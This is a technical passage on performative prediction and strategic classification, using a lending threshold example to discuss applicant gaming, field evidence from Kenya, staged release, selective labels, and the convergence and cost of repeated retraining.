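with the result kept between 0 and 1. The term α_D depends on the decision and has size 0.01, and α_Y depends on the outcome and has size 0.005. Someone with a score of 0.6 who gets a loan and repays it therefore moves to 0.609. After ten such rounds, the score would be about 0.70. Liu and colleagues chose the two sizes so that the decision would matter more than the outcome, and did not estimate them from data.

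Each round's population then serves as the source distribution for the next. The source-optimal classifier again had a positive excess, which stayed below the upper bound, and the lower bounds were positive. Adding an L1 or L2 training penalty, which keeps the model's weights small, did not clearly reduce the excess at any of three strengths. There is little reason to expect a reduction, because these penalties do not depend on how people respond, and in this simulation nobody chooses features to suit the weights.

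The experiment takes only the starting distribution of scores from real data and simulates the repayments, the features and the response. It meets the covariate-shift assumption only approximately, because the lender's main feature determines Q only to within about 0.07, and the average Q for a given feature value changes as the scores move. The results show that the inequalities still hold under this small violation, but they cannot show whether a loan raises a real borrower's score by 1%, by 10% or at all.

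### A field experiment in Kenya

Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, paid people to game a published rule. They recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi and installed an app that recorded over 1,000 indicators of phone use, such as the number of calls and texts. The app imitated those of digital lenders, which score applicants on the same kind of data. At the time, 27% of Kenyan adults had an outstanding loan from such a lender. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so they paid participants based on what the app predicted about them, such as whether they had a high income.

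Each week, the app gave every participant one of three kinds of challenge:

- **Control.** The participant received a fixed sum whatever they did. These weeks showed how people normally used their phones.
- **Simple.** The participant earned or lost money for one behaviour, such as 3 shillings for each text sent in the evening. The researchers chose the behaviour and the rate at random.
- **Complex.** The participant could earn up to 1,000 shillings, about $10, if the app guessed that they were, say, a high earner. Some saw only this goal. Others also saw the formula and a calculator with sliders for trying out different behaviour.

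A response model was fitted to data from the control and simple weeks, then tested on the complex weeks. The model assumes that the cost of changing a behaviour grows with the square of the change. If a rule pays β cents per action and the behaviour has cost parameter c, a person does β/c more of it.

The online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026) lists estimated cost parameters of 0.035 for sending a text, 0.48 for making a call and 1.11 for receiving one. A payment of one cent per action should therefore produce about 29 extra texts a week but only two extra calls. Directly comparing weeks with and without the payment gives 25 extra texts for each cent, but with a standard error of 16.

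Manipulation harms a linear rule only when some people manipulate more than others. If everyone manipulated equally, every score would rise by the same amount, and subtracting that amount would correct the scores. In the 2020 estimates, however, someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found manipulation 2.5 times as easy as someone at the 10th. People with the same income then end up with different scores, so the scores don't distinguish high earners from skilled manipulators.

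Björkegren and colleagues used the estimated costs to train a *strategy-robust* rule, which minimises the error expected after people have responded. They compared it with LASSO, a form of linear regression that keeps only a few useful features. For income, the robust rule dropped incoming texts, which LASSO had used, and put less weight on outgoing calls. The next table gives the root mean squared error, in dollars, that the response model predicts for these rules.

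| Predicted trait | Rule | Formula hidden | Formula published | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | LASSO | 3.572 | 3.876 | 8.5% |
| Income | Robust, costs from a survey | 3.577 | 3.644 | 1.9% |
| Income | Robust, costs from the experiment | 3.584 | 3.591 | 0.2% |
| Intelligence | LASSO | 4.972 | 4.988 | 0.3% |
| Intelligence | Robust, costs from a survey | 4.982 | 4.989 | 0.1% |
| Intelligence | Robust, costs from the experiment | 4.973 | 4.975 | less than 0.1% |

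The observed losses were larger. An earlier draft of *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) reports that publishing the formula worsened the performance of standard rules by 23% (standard error 5.9 percentage points) and that of robust rules by 9.3% (standard error 4.2; the 2020 version gave about 8%). So the response model ranked the rules correctly but seems to have underestimated the losses for both. The comparison is rough because the observed figures pool all the traits in the complex challenges, while the table covers two traits and slightly revised rules.

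The gap may arise partly because the model treats each behaviour separately. In the simple challenges, payments for one behaviour sometimes changed another. For example, people paid for missed incoming calls also seemed to send more texts, perhaps to ask their contacts to ring. Björkegren and colleagues could not estimate most of these side effects precisely, so they set them all to zero. Participants also reacted less to penalties than to rewards of the same size, which a quadratic cost does not allow for.

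This is stronger evidence than any simulation, but it covers a narrow case. Phone use explained under 3% of the variation in income, so even the best rule predicted income poorly, and a more accurate classifier might lose more or less accuracy. Each challenge lasted a week, which gave people little time to discover new tricks, although the researchers had discussed ways of changing phone behaviour with them at enrolment. Sending texts does not make anyone richer, so the experiment tested gaming, not improvement.

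#### Cheaper ways to measure the response

A lender is unlikely to run randomised challenges for months, but the table suggests that a survey could replace part of the experiment. Björkegren and colleagues asked people how they would respond to hypothetical payments and trained another robust rule on the answers. For income, when the formula is public, this rule avoids about 80% as much error as the rule trained on the experimental costs. The survey answers understated how much the behaviours differ. They implied that a call was only 1.4 times as costly to manipulate as a text, compared with 14 times in the experiment. They also implied that receiving a text was slightly more costly to manipulate than making a call, while the experiment found it far less costly. The 80% figure is a prediction from the fitted model, because no participant faced the survey-based rule.

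Lenders also see most applicants only once, whereas the experiment followed people over many weeks. To imitate this, Björkegren and colleagues kept one randomly chosen incentivised week per person and estimated the costs again. Averaged over many draws, the new costs had a correlation of 0.9987 with the original ones. This average overstates how well the method would work for a lender, who would have only one draw.

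### Releasing the classifier in stages

A lender can test its forecast by first applying the new rule to a random sample of its applicants. It needs to tell them which rule they face before they apply, or they cannot respond to it. Neighbours and colleagues tell each other what they know, so it is safer to randomise whole towns or branches than individuals. The lender should also disclose as much about the rule in the pilot as it will in the full release, because in Kenya, people who knew only the goal responded differently from those who had the formula.

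The check then has three stages, each slower than the one before.

**Applications.** Within weeks, the lender can compare the new scores and its own decisions with the forecast. In the loan example with a threshold of 0.5, the response model with B = 0.2 predicts an acceptance rate of 0.60, compared with 0.50 if the population does not respond. The lender needs about 150 applications to distinguish the two with a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the response. Distinguishing B = 0.2 from B = 0.1, where the acceptance rate is 0.55, takes about 600 applications.

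The acceptance rate cannot separate all models, because different responses can push the same number of people over the threshold. The spread of scores around the threshold reveals more:

| Score | Old applicants | Forecast, B = 0.1 | Forecast, B = 0.2 | Everyone within 0.2 moves onto the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 to 0.4 | 10% | 10% | 7.5% | 0% |
| 0.4 to 0.5 | 10% | 5% | 2.5% | 0% |
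| 0.5 to 0.6 | 10% | 15% | 17.5% | 30% |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 10% | 10% | 12.5% | 10% |

A lender that finds 30% of applicants between 0.5 and 0.6 should discard the model with B = 0.2 before issuing many loans. If the observed distribution matches a model's prediction, that supports the model's predictions about which applicants move and where they end up, but not about who repays.

**Early outcomes.** The induced risk at this threshold is 0.25 if applicants improve and about 0.263 if they game the score. To detect the difference, the lender needs

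n = ( (1.645 × √(0.25 × 0.75) + 0.842 × √(0.263 × 0.737)) / 0.0133 )² ≈ 6,600

applicants with known outcomes. The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 correspond to the 5% and 80% above, and 0.0133 is the unrounded difference between the two risks. This treats 0.25 as a known benchmark. If the economy may have changed in the meantime, the lender has to compare the pilot with another group that faces no response, and the requirement rises to about 13,300 in each group.

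The lender needs far fewer loans if it looks only at scores between 0.5 and 0.7, where all the drift occurs and 30% of applicants end up. In this range, 41.1% of applicants default if they have improved, and 45.6% if they have gamed the classifier. Detecting this difference takes about 760 loans in the range, or roughly 2,500 applicants overall. This assumes that the old records give the exact default rate at each score. With few old records, the lender needs more new loans.

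**Later outcomes.** A pilot that passes both checks has tested only how people have responded so far. Björkegren and colleagues cite a Bloomberg report about a fraudster who studied a digital lender for several months with 30 SIM cards, worked out its algorithm and took $30,000 in one day. The lender's data from those months would not have shown a change in the population. They also cite a study of fish sellers in Chile, where stricter enforcement of a sales ban helped the sellers learn how inspections worked and evade them better. A lender should therefore keep comparing outcomes with the forecast after the full release, particularly among applicants just above the threshold.

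### Estimating accuracy before the outcomes arrive

While the lender waits for repayments, it can try to estimate its error rate from the new applications alone. Methods for doing this usually rely on the classifier's *confidence*, the probability it assigns to its decision being right. In the loan example, this is the score for an accepted applicant and 1 minus the score for a rejected one.

The simplest estimate of accuracy is the classifier's average confidence on the new applications. *Average thresholded confidence*, which Garg and colleagues proposed in 2022, instead uses the share of new applications whose confidence is above a cut-off. The analyst picks the cut-off so that the share of old applications above it equals the known accuracy on the old data.

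With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier correctly classifies 75% of old applicants, and 75% of old applicants have a confidence above 0.625. After the response, applicants have moved from just below the threshold to just above it, but the share of applicants at each confidence level is unchanged. Both methods therefore estimate the induced risk at 0.25. This estimate is correct if the applicants have improved and too low if they are gaming the classifier.

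With a threshold of 0.6, the methods disagree:

| | Estimated or true induced risk |
|---|---|
| Average confidence | 0.240 |
| Average thresholded confidence | 0.188 |
| True value, improvement | 0.240 |
| True value, gaming | 0.253 |

Average confidence is exact under improvement, because a score of 0.7 still means a 70% chance of repayment. It needs the same assumption as reweighting, and a classifier whose confidence is accurate at every score. Average thresholded confidence fails even under improvement. Most of the successful applicants end up with scores above its cut-off of 0.63, and the method counts all of those as correct decisions, although about a third will default. It can work well when the share of cases above the cut-off rises and falls with accuracy, as it may when photographs become blurred or a hospital changes its scanner, but the share no longer tracks accuracy when applicants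 collect above a threshold.

Any method of this kind fails when applicants game the classifier. They change exactly the features that make it confident, and its confidence is the same as if they had improved, because the applications are the same. In the noise-free example, the classifier is certain about everyone, so both methods estimate an error rate of 0, but the true rate is 0.10 if the movers are gaming.

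The estimate can also overstate the lender's risk. If everyone within 0.2 of a threshold of 0.5 games their way to exactly 0.5, they all have the lowest possible confidence. Average thresholded confidence then counts them all as mistakes and estimates the risk at 0.325. The true risk is 0.29, because some of those applicants would have repaid anyway. A lender can use these estimates as an early warning that something has changed, but it still needs repayment data to know its error rate.

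### Outcomes that never arrive

Even after the loans fall due, a lender sees only the outcomes of the people it accepted. Researchers call these *selective labels*. In the gaming version with a threshold of 0.5, the lender accepts 60% of applicants and learns that 30% of them default, which accounts for errors on 18.2% of all applicants. It rejected the other 40% and may have been wrong about any number of them, from none to all. From these outcomes alone, the lender can tell only that the induced risk is between 0.18 and 0.58.

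Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, show that a lender can go badly wrong if it ignores the missing outcomes. In their example, everyone would repay. A feature x is +1 for 10% of people and −1 for the rest. The lender scores each person as θx, with θ between zero and some maximum, and accepts scores of zero or more. With all outcomes, the best θ is 0, which accepts everybody. But a lender that starts with any positive θ accepts only people with x = +1. They all repay, so refitting on their records pushes θ to its maximum. The lender sees no mistakes in its data, although it wrongly rejects 90% of the population.

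The population in this example does not respond to the classifier, so missing outcomes are enough to cause the failure. The example is extreme because the model has no intercept and cannot predict that everyone repays. A more flexible model might avoid the failure, but the lender could not use the accepted borrowers' records to check whether it had.

Valdrighi and colleagues use the recorded outcomes for accepted people and assume that each rejected person's chance of repayment lies between a lower limit l and an upper limit u. They then train against a loss at least as high as the expected loss anywhere in that interval. For a linear model with logarithmic loss, one round of this training gives parameters whose distance from those with complete data is at most

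(R/γ) × average over all applicants of (u − l), counting accepted applicants as 0

where R is the largest possible length of a feature vector and γ measures how sharply the loss curves around its minimum. The distance shrinks if the lender rejects fewer people or knows more about those it rejects. In a lending experiment with a fairness penalty, this method performed almost as well as retraining with every outcome.

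The same limits give an interval for the induced risk. If the lender believes that each rejected applicant's chance of repayment is within 0.1 of their score, the induced risk in the gaming version lies between 0.228 and 0.303, which includes the true value of 0.263. The lender should calculate this interval directly and not use the training loss to estimate the risk. To keep that loss smooth, Valdrighi and colleagues combine the two ends of the interval in a formula that adds up to 0.69 nats for each rejected applicant, and it adds the full 0.69 even when l equals u and nothing is uncertain. With 40% of applicants rejected, that would raise the average loss by 0.28 nats. A constant addition does not change which model has the lowest loss, but it makes the loss unreliable as an estimate of the risk.

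The lender can take the limits from old records if it used to accept people with low scores and if those who stay below the threshold resemble earlier borrowers with the same scores. In the loan example they do, because success depends only on the score and chance. In practice, the most capable applicants may be the ones who cross the threshold, and those who remain may repay less often than the earlier borrowers did.

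The lender can avoid this assumption by accepting a few randomly chosen applicants whom its rule would reject. In the loan example, making 200 such loans would give an estimate of the rejected group's contribution to the induced risk with a standard error of 0.011, but about 160 of them would default. A lender might accept that expense for small loans, but a court could hardly release defendants at random to find out who would reoffend.

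## Choosing between an estimate and repeated retraining

A lender that distrusts its forecast can instead observe how applicants respond. It deploys a classifier, waits until people have adapted and their loans have come due, refits on the new data and deploys the result. After enough rounds, it may reach a classifier that retraining no longer changes, without modelling why people change. Whether this happens depends on how strongly people respond and on the loss function the lender minimises, and the resulting classifier may still not be the best one.

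### When retraining settles

Perdomo and colleagues call this procedure repeated risk minimization. If θ(t) stands for the model deployed in round t, then

θ(t + 1) = the model with the lowest risk on the distribution that θ(t) induces

Retraining stops when a refit returns the model already in use, which is then performatively stable. In the coin example with μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.1, each refit sets θ to 0.2 plus a tenth of the value just deployed. A forecaster who starts at 0.200 moves to 0.220, then to 0.222, and each round reduces the distance to the stable value by 90%.

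Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges in this way under three conditions:

- **Sensitivity.** When the model's parameters change by one unit, the induced distribution moves by a transport distance of at most ε.
- **Strong convexity.** As a function of the parameters, the loss curves upward everywhere at a rate of at least γ, so it has a single, well-defined lowest point.
- **Joint smoothness.** The slope of the loss changes by at most β when the parameters or the data change by one unit.

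Suppose two lenders deploy models that are one unit apart. Their data then differ by at most ε, which changes the slope of the average loss by at most εβ. Because the loss has a curvature of at least γ, its lowest point moves by at most εβ/γ. If this ratio is below 1, or equivalently if ε is below γ/β, every refit brings the models closer together, and retraining converges to a unique stable model:

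distance to the stable model after t rounds ≤ (εβ/γ)^t × starting distance

In the coin example, β and γ are both 2, so the ratio is 0.1, exactly the rate at which the forecasts converge.

Retraining can fail if any one of the conditions is missing. In one of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, the outcome is 1 if the forecast is below 1/2 and 0 otherwise. A forecaster who announces 1 sees the outcome 0 and switches to 0, then sees the outcome 1 and switches back. No forecast is stable because the response jumps at 1/2, even though the loss is well behaved.

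Real lenders also work with samples. Perdomo and colleagues' proof requires a number of records per round that grows roughly as 1/δ^m, where δ is the distance from the stable model that the lender will tolerate and m is the number of features plus one for the label. With a dozen features, halving δ multiplies the requirement by 2¹³, or about 8,000. Fewer records may be enough in practice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

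#### Stable and optimal models

Perdomo and colleagues show that any stable model is within 2Lε/γ of any model with the lowest induced risk, where L is the most the loss can change per unit of movement in the data. In the coin example, with θ limited to 0.5 so that forecasts remain probabilities, L is 1 and the bound is 0.1. The two models are at 0.222 and 0.250, so the true distance is 0.028.

The bound is informative only when ε is small. With μ = 0.1 and ε = 0.6, retraining still converges, to θ = 0.25, where the expected squared error is 0.1875. The most extreme forecast, θ = 0.5, has an error of only 0.10. The bound on the distance between these two values of θ is 0.6, which is more than the whole range of θ, so the forecaster could not have used it to tell that retraining would settle on a worse forecast.

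Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that stable models are easier to recognise than optimal ones, because a lender only has to refit its model on current data and see whether the model changes.

### Retraining the lender's threshold

The theorem doesn't cover the loan example because the 0–1 loss of a threshold rule is neither convex nor smooth. The scores do respond gradually enough, since moving the threshold by 0.01 shifts their distribution by a transport distance of only about 0.002. The two runs below assume that in every round applicants start from their original scores and respond to the new threshold. They also assume that the lender learns every outcome, including those of rejected applicants.

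Under improvement, a threshold of 0.5 is performatively stable, so a lender that starts there keeps it however often it retrains. A lender that starts at the better threshold of 0.6 leaves it after one round of retraining.

Under gaming, the lender again starts at 0.5, the best threshold on the source data. Consider the applicants who end up at a distance s above it:

1. Those who had this score all along have density 1 and repay with probability 0.5 + s.
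2. The newcomers have density 1 − s/B. They come in equal numbers from every distance up to B − s below the threshold, so on average they repay with probability 0.5 − (B − s)/2.
3. The refitted threshold lies where the surplus of repayers in the established group equals the deficit among the newcomers: s = (1 − s/B) × (B − s)/2.
4. This simplifies to s² − 4Bs + B² = 0, and the solution below B is s = (2 − √3)B = 0.0536.

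The lender therefore raises its threshold to about 0.554. People respond, and the newcomers just above the threshold now start from higher scores. Half of the applicants at the threshold are newcomers, who repay 45.4% of the time, and half are established applicants, who repay 55.4% of the time, so together they repay slightly more than half the time. Applicants who remain between 0.5 and 0.554 also repay more than half the time. Everyone from 0.5 upwards is now worth accepting, so refitting returns the threshold to 0.5.

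| Round | Threshold | Risk the lender expects from its latest data | Induced risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.263 |
| 2 | 0.554 | 0.258 | 0.255 |
| 3 | 0.500 | 0.255 | 0.263 |
| 4 | 0.554 | 0.258 | 0.255 |

The cycle never ends, because no threshold is stable. Any threshold above 0.5 excludes some people who would probably repay, and any threshold at or below 0.5 admits newcomers who would probably default. The best threshold is 0.6, with an induced risk of 0.253, but a lender that starts there also moves to 0.5 the first time it retrains.

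Moving the threshold back to 0.5 appears to reduce the risk by 0.0003 on the data from round 2, but it actually raises the risk by 0.008. A real lender would probably not make this move from its new loans alone. With a threshold of 0.554, it sees no outcomes below that score, and most people repay in every score band it accepts. It would stay at 0.554, so the missing outcomes would happen to help it. If it used old records in place of the missing outcomes, it would resume the cycle.

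### What later work changed

Much of the later research makes each round of retraining less demanding or relaxes the conditions on the loss. Perdomo and colleagues had already shown that a lender can take one small step towards the refitted model in each round, provided the response is weak enough. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe methods that update the model after every new observation and converge under similar assumptions. The guarantee is weaker for losses that are not convex. The lender reaches a model that small adjustments would barely improve on the data collected while it is in use, but that model may still be far from the best.

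*Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) assumes that people respond to a model's predictions rather than its parameters. The loss then only has to be convex in the predictions, which is realistic for a neural network. In other work, people respond gradually, with each round starting from where the last one ended. According to Kehrenberg and colleagues, retraining still converges there if the response is weak, but the bound on the distance to the optimum is looser. When several lenders retrain on the same population, their models can also swing chaotically.

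*Federated Bilevel Performative Prediction* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2026) extends retraining to many organisations that solve two nested learning problems together without pooling their data. Its convergence result still requires the population's response to be weaker than a threshold.

In *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024) retrain on data from earlier rounds as well as the latest. They prove that this reaches a stable model for a broader class of problems, and it converged faster on their benchmarks. In the gaming version of the loan example, there is no stable threshold to reach. But a lender that pools its last two rounds uses a threshold of 0.554 in two rounds out of three instead of one out of two, and its average risk falls from 0.259 to 0.258.

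#### Strong responses

*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) departs furthest from the original theorem. It assumes that the average outcome after deployment is a *stable signal*, which does not depend on the model, plus β times the model's prediction. Here β measures feedback and is unrelated to the smoothness above. Hardt's example is a platform that predicts how long visitors will watch each video and displays videos with high predictions more prominently. A video's quality is the stable signal, and prominent display adds to its watch time.

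Without any penalty, retraining under squared error converges only if β is between −1 and 1. Hardt adds a penalty of δ times the squared prediction, which shrinks all predictions towards zero. The update becomes

new prediction = (stable signal + β × old prediction) / (1 + δ)

and it converges whenever the size of β is below 1 + δ, so a large enough penalty can control any amount of feedback. With positive feedback, the predictions then settle on a positive multiple of the stable signal, and the platform ranks its videos by quality even if its own display accounts for most of the watching.

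The predictions rank outcomes correctly, but their values can be badly wrong. Suppose β = 2 and δ = 4, and two videos have stable signals of 3 and 6 minutes. The predictions converge to 1 and 2 minutes, while visitors actually watch for 5 and 10. In general, outcomes at the end of this process are 1 + δ times the predictions. This doesn't matter to a platform that only needs an ordering, but a lender that compares a forecast with a fixed cut-off would make many mistakes. Hardt's results also require a loss whose best prediction depends linearly on the deployed prediction, which excludes the 0–1 error of a threshold rule.

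His most useful result for estimation is that two refits are enough to calculate the strength of the feedback, ε. In the coin example, the forecaster moves from 0.200 to 0.220 and then to 0.222. The second move is a tenth of the first, so ε is 0.1, and subtracting the feedback gives μ = 0.2. Hardt uses this to go directly to the stable model. The forecaster can do better by using ε and μ to compute the optimum, μ/(1 − 2ε) = 0.25, which further retraining would never reach. But this works only if the response is linear and stays the same between rounds.

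### Searching for the optimum by deploying

Retraining misses the optimum because each refit treats the latest distribution as fixed. In the coin example, the slope of the induced risk at θ is the sum of two terms. The first is the change in error on the current data, which is zero at the stable value of 0.222. The second, −2εθ, comes from the population's response and equals −0.044 at that value. Refitting ignores the second term, so it stops at 0.222, even though raising θ slightly, which makes the forecasts more extreme, would lower the risk.

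*Derivative-free* methods estimate the whole slope of the induced risk by deploying slightly different models and comparing their measured risks. Kehrenberg and colleagues also describe a method by Izzo and colleagues that uses successive deployments to estimate how the data change with the model, then adds the effect of that change to the slope. Methods that follow a slope find the optimum if the induced risk has a single dip, but they may stop in the wrong dip if it has several.

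*Bandit* methods, named after slot machines whose payoffs a gambler learns only by playing, can find the optimum without this assumption. They try models across the whole range and rule out those that cannot be best. Jagadeesan and colleagues improved on the standard approach by using more than the measured risk of each trial. Once a lender has deployed θ′ and collected its data, it can evaluate any other model θ on them, and

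induced risk of θ ≤ risk of θ on D(θ′) + L × ε × distance between θ and θ′

A matching lower bound lets the lender discard θ without deploying it. (Kehrenberg and colleagues print the formula with the two models swapped. With ε = 0, their version would imply that every model is at least as good as every other.) The method needs only a gradual response and a loss without jumps, but it needs many deployments when the model has more than a few adjustable weights.

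The loan example is an easy case because the induced risk is a parabola in the threshold. Under improvement, thresholds of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 have induced risks of 0.28, 0.25 and 0.24, and the parabola through these points is lowest at 0.6. Gaming adds the same 0.013 to all three risks, so the search still finds 0.6, and the lender doesn't need to know whether applicants are improving or gaming.

However, the lender needs about 45,000 known outcomes at each of the three thresholds to estimate the curve's curvature with a standard error of a quarter of the true value. If it tries 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 instead, it needs only about 2,900 at each, because the curve bends far more between those points. But at 0.3 the lender misjudges 33% of applicants, nine percentage points more than at the best threshold. Spacing the thresholds more widely therefore shortens the search but does more harm to the applicants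 in it.

### What a round costs

The main drawback of repeated retraining is usually the wait for outcomes. The table shows how many rounds of retraining it takes to reduce the distance to a stable model to 5% of its starting value, and how long those rounds last.

| Distance left after each round | Rounds needed | If outcomes take a day | If outcomes take two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 | 2 days | 4 years |
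| 50% | 5 | 5 days | 10 years |
| 80% | 14 | 14 days | 28 years |
| 95% | 59 | 59 days | 118 years |

Kehrenberg and colleagues conclude that repeated retraining is practical only when samples are easy to obtain, which in most of the literature means they come from a simulation. But a lender with a trustworthy simulation already has a response model and could use that model to estimate the induced risk directly. If the lender has to rely on real samples and people adapt slowly, Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no solution.

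Repeated retraining also harms the people being classified. In the gaming run, 10% of applicants raise their scores in response to the threshold of 0.5. The refit to 0.554 would reject nearly half of them at their new scores, wasting their effort. Each round at 0.5 produces about 100 more wrong decisions per 10,000 applicants than the best threshold would. Someone wrongly refused a mortgage can't recover the lost years when the lender corrects its rule.

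In the 2023 version of *Model Transferability with Responsive Decision Subjects*, Chen and colleagues add that retraining leads to another round of responses as soon as the lender deploys the new classifier. This drawback remains even if retraining takes little computing.

A lender that relies on an estimate can choose a poor threshold because its response model is wrong or because a loose bound makes it too cautious. These errors can be tolerable. In the improvement version, a lender that assumes any budget above 0 and up to 0.3 still picks a better threshold than the 0.5 that retraining returns. But if the model assumes the wrong kind of response, and not just the wrong budget, the lender cannot detect the mistake from its old records, whereas each round of retraining at least produces real data on how people respond.

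### Rules for when to retrain

Researchers have separately studied when retraining is worth its cost. In *When to retrain a machine learning model*, Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025) look for the schedule that minimizes the total cost of mistakes and retraining over T periods. They prove that the best schedule includes at most T − √(α/L) rounds of retraining, where α is the cost of retraining once divided by the cost of getting every case in a period wrong, and L is the largest difference in error rate, in any period, between models trained one period apart.

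Suppose a refit costs $36,000 and the lender makes 1,000 decisions a month, with each mistake costing $1,000. Then α is 0.036. If L is 0.001, the bound allows up to 30 refits in 36 months, but this limit can be lowered. Dropping a refit that comes j months after the previous one and k months before the next adds at most jkL to the errors, so the refit is worthwhile only if jk is at least α/L = 36. Two neighbouring gaps must then add up to at least 12 months, so at most six refits fit in the 36 months.

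Future error rates are unknown, so Regol and colleagues forecast them from the past performance of earlier models and account for the forecast's uncertainty. Their method beat existing ones on seven datasets. But their formulation assumes that the data change only with time, so it leaves out shifts that the model causes. For example, in the improvement version of the loan example, the refit from 0.6 to 0.5 looks slightly worthwhile on the latest data but raises the error rate once people respond.

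*Retraining as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2026) proposes a simpler rule: retrain when the probability that the data have shifted exceeds the cost of an unnecessary refit divided by the cost of leaving a real shift uncorrected. If these costs are $36,000 and $120,000, the lender should retrain when a shift is more than 30% likely. The paper recommends raising the estimated probability of a shift around known interventions such as price changes. When people respond to a classifier, each deployment is an intervention, and a shift is almost certain every time. Following the rule would then mean a refit after every deployment, including the ones that move the lender from 0.554 back to 0.5.

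Both rules compare the old model with the refitted one on data that the old model produced. To allow for the response, the lender should retrain only if

number of decisions × cost of a mistake × (current induced risk − forecast induced risk of the refitted classifier) > cost of the refit

In the gaming run, moving from 0.5 to 0.554 saves about $78,000 over 10,000 decisions, more than twice the price of a refit, and moving back loses the same amount. The lender needs a response model to know this in advance, so even if it retrains, it still has to forecast unless it is willing to learn from its mistakes.

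### Which method to use

The choice depends on how much certainty the decision requires. The natural standard for comparison is the current rule, whose error rate the lender knows from experience. Suppose the lender wants to replace that rule with a threshold of 0.6, which has a source risk of 0.26. Suppose also that the lender is confident that at most 15% of applicants will change.

The old rule misclassifies 45% of applicants. Given the share of movers, the new threshold's induced risk is at most 0.41. Even that worst case is better than the old rule, so the lender can deploy the new threshold without modelling anyone's behaviour.

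When the old rule is wrong about 30% of the time, the bound can no longer show whether the new threshold is better, so the lender should model how applicants respond. With budgets of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, under both improvement and gaming, the induced risk ranges from 0.23 to 0.26, which is below the old rule's risk in every case. The lender can deploy the new threshold and check the forecast as outcomes arrive, bearing in mind that the true response may not be among those it modelled.

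**The old rule has an error rate of 25.5%.** In this case, five of the six models put the new threshold's risk below the old rule's, but the model with a budget of 0.3 and gaming puts it at 0.26. A staged release can separate the cases, and the lender may not have to wait for repayments, because the acceptance rate would be 0.50 with a budget of 0.2 and 0.55 with a budget of 0.3. About 600 applications are enough to tell these rates apart. With a budget of 0.2, the new threshold is better whether applicants improve or game, so the lender needs to find out who repays only if the acceptance rate is near 0.55. If the decisions are too serious for a trial, or the applicants cannot be divided into groups, the lender should keep the old rule, because the possible gain is small and it cannot rule out a loss.

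**When responses are mild, outcomes arrive quickly and errors are easy to reverse**, retraining is the better choice. A navigation app is a typical case. In the earlier example, a road becomes busy with probability 0.9 − 0.6p when the app announces a probability of p. The app starts from old data and announces 0.9. If it refits every day, its next seven forecasts are 0.36, 0.68, 0.49, 0.61, 0.54, 0.58 and 0.55, the last of which is within 0.01 of the stable forecast, 0.5625. This requires no model of how drivers respond, but the app gives poor directions for a few days.

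The app's operator should still watch whether the corrections are shrinking. If drivers reacted twice as strongly, so that the probability was the larger of 0.9 − 1.2p and zero, daily refits would alternate between 0.9 and 0 indefinitely. If the operator averaged each refit with the previous forecast, the forecasts would instead run 0.9, 0.45, 0.405 and 0.4095, and settle at 0.409.
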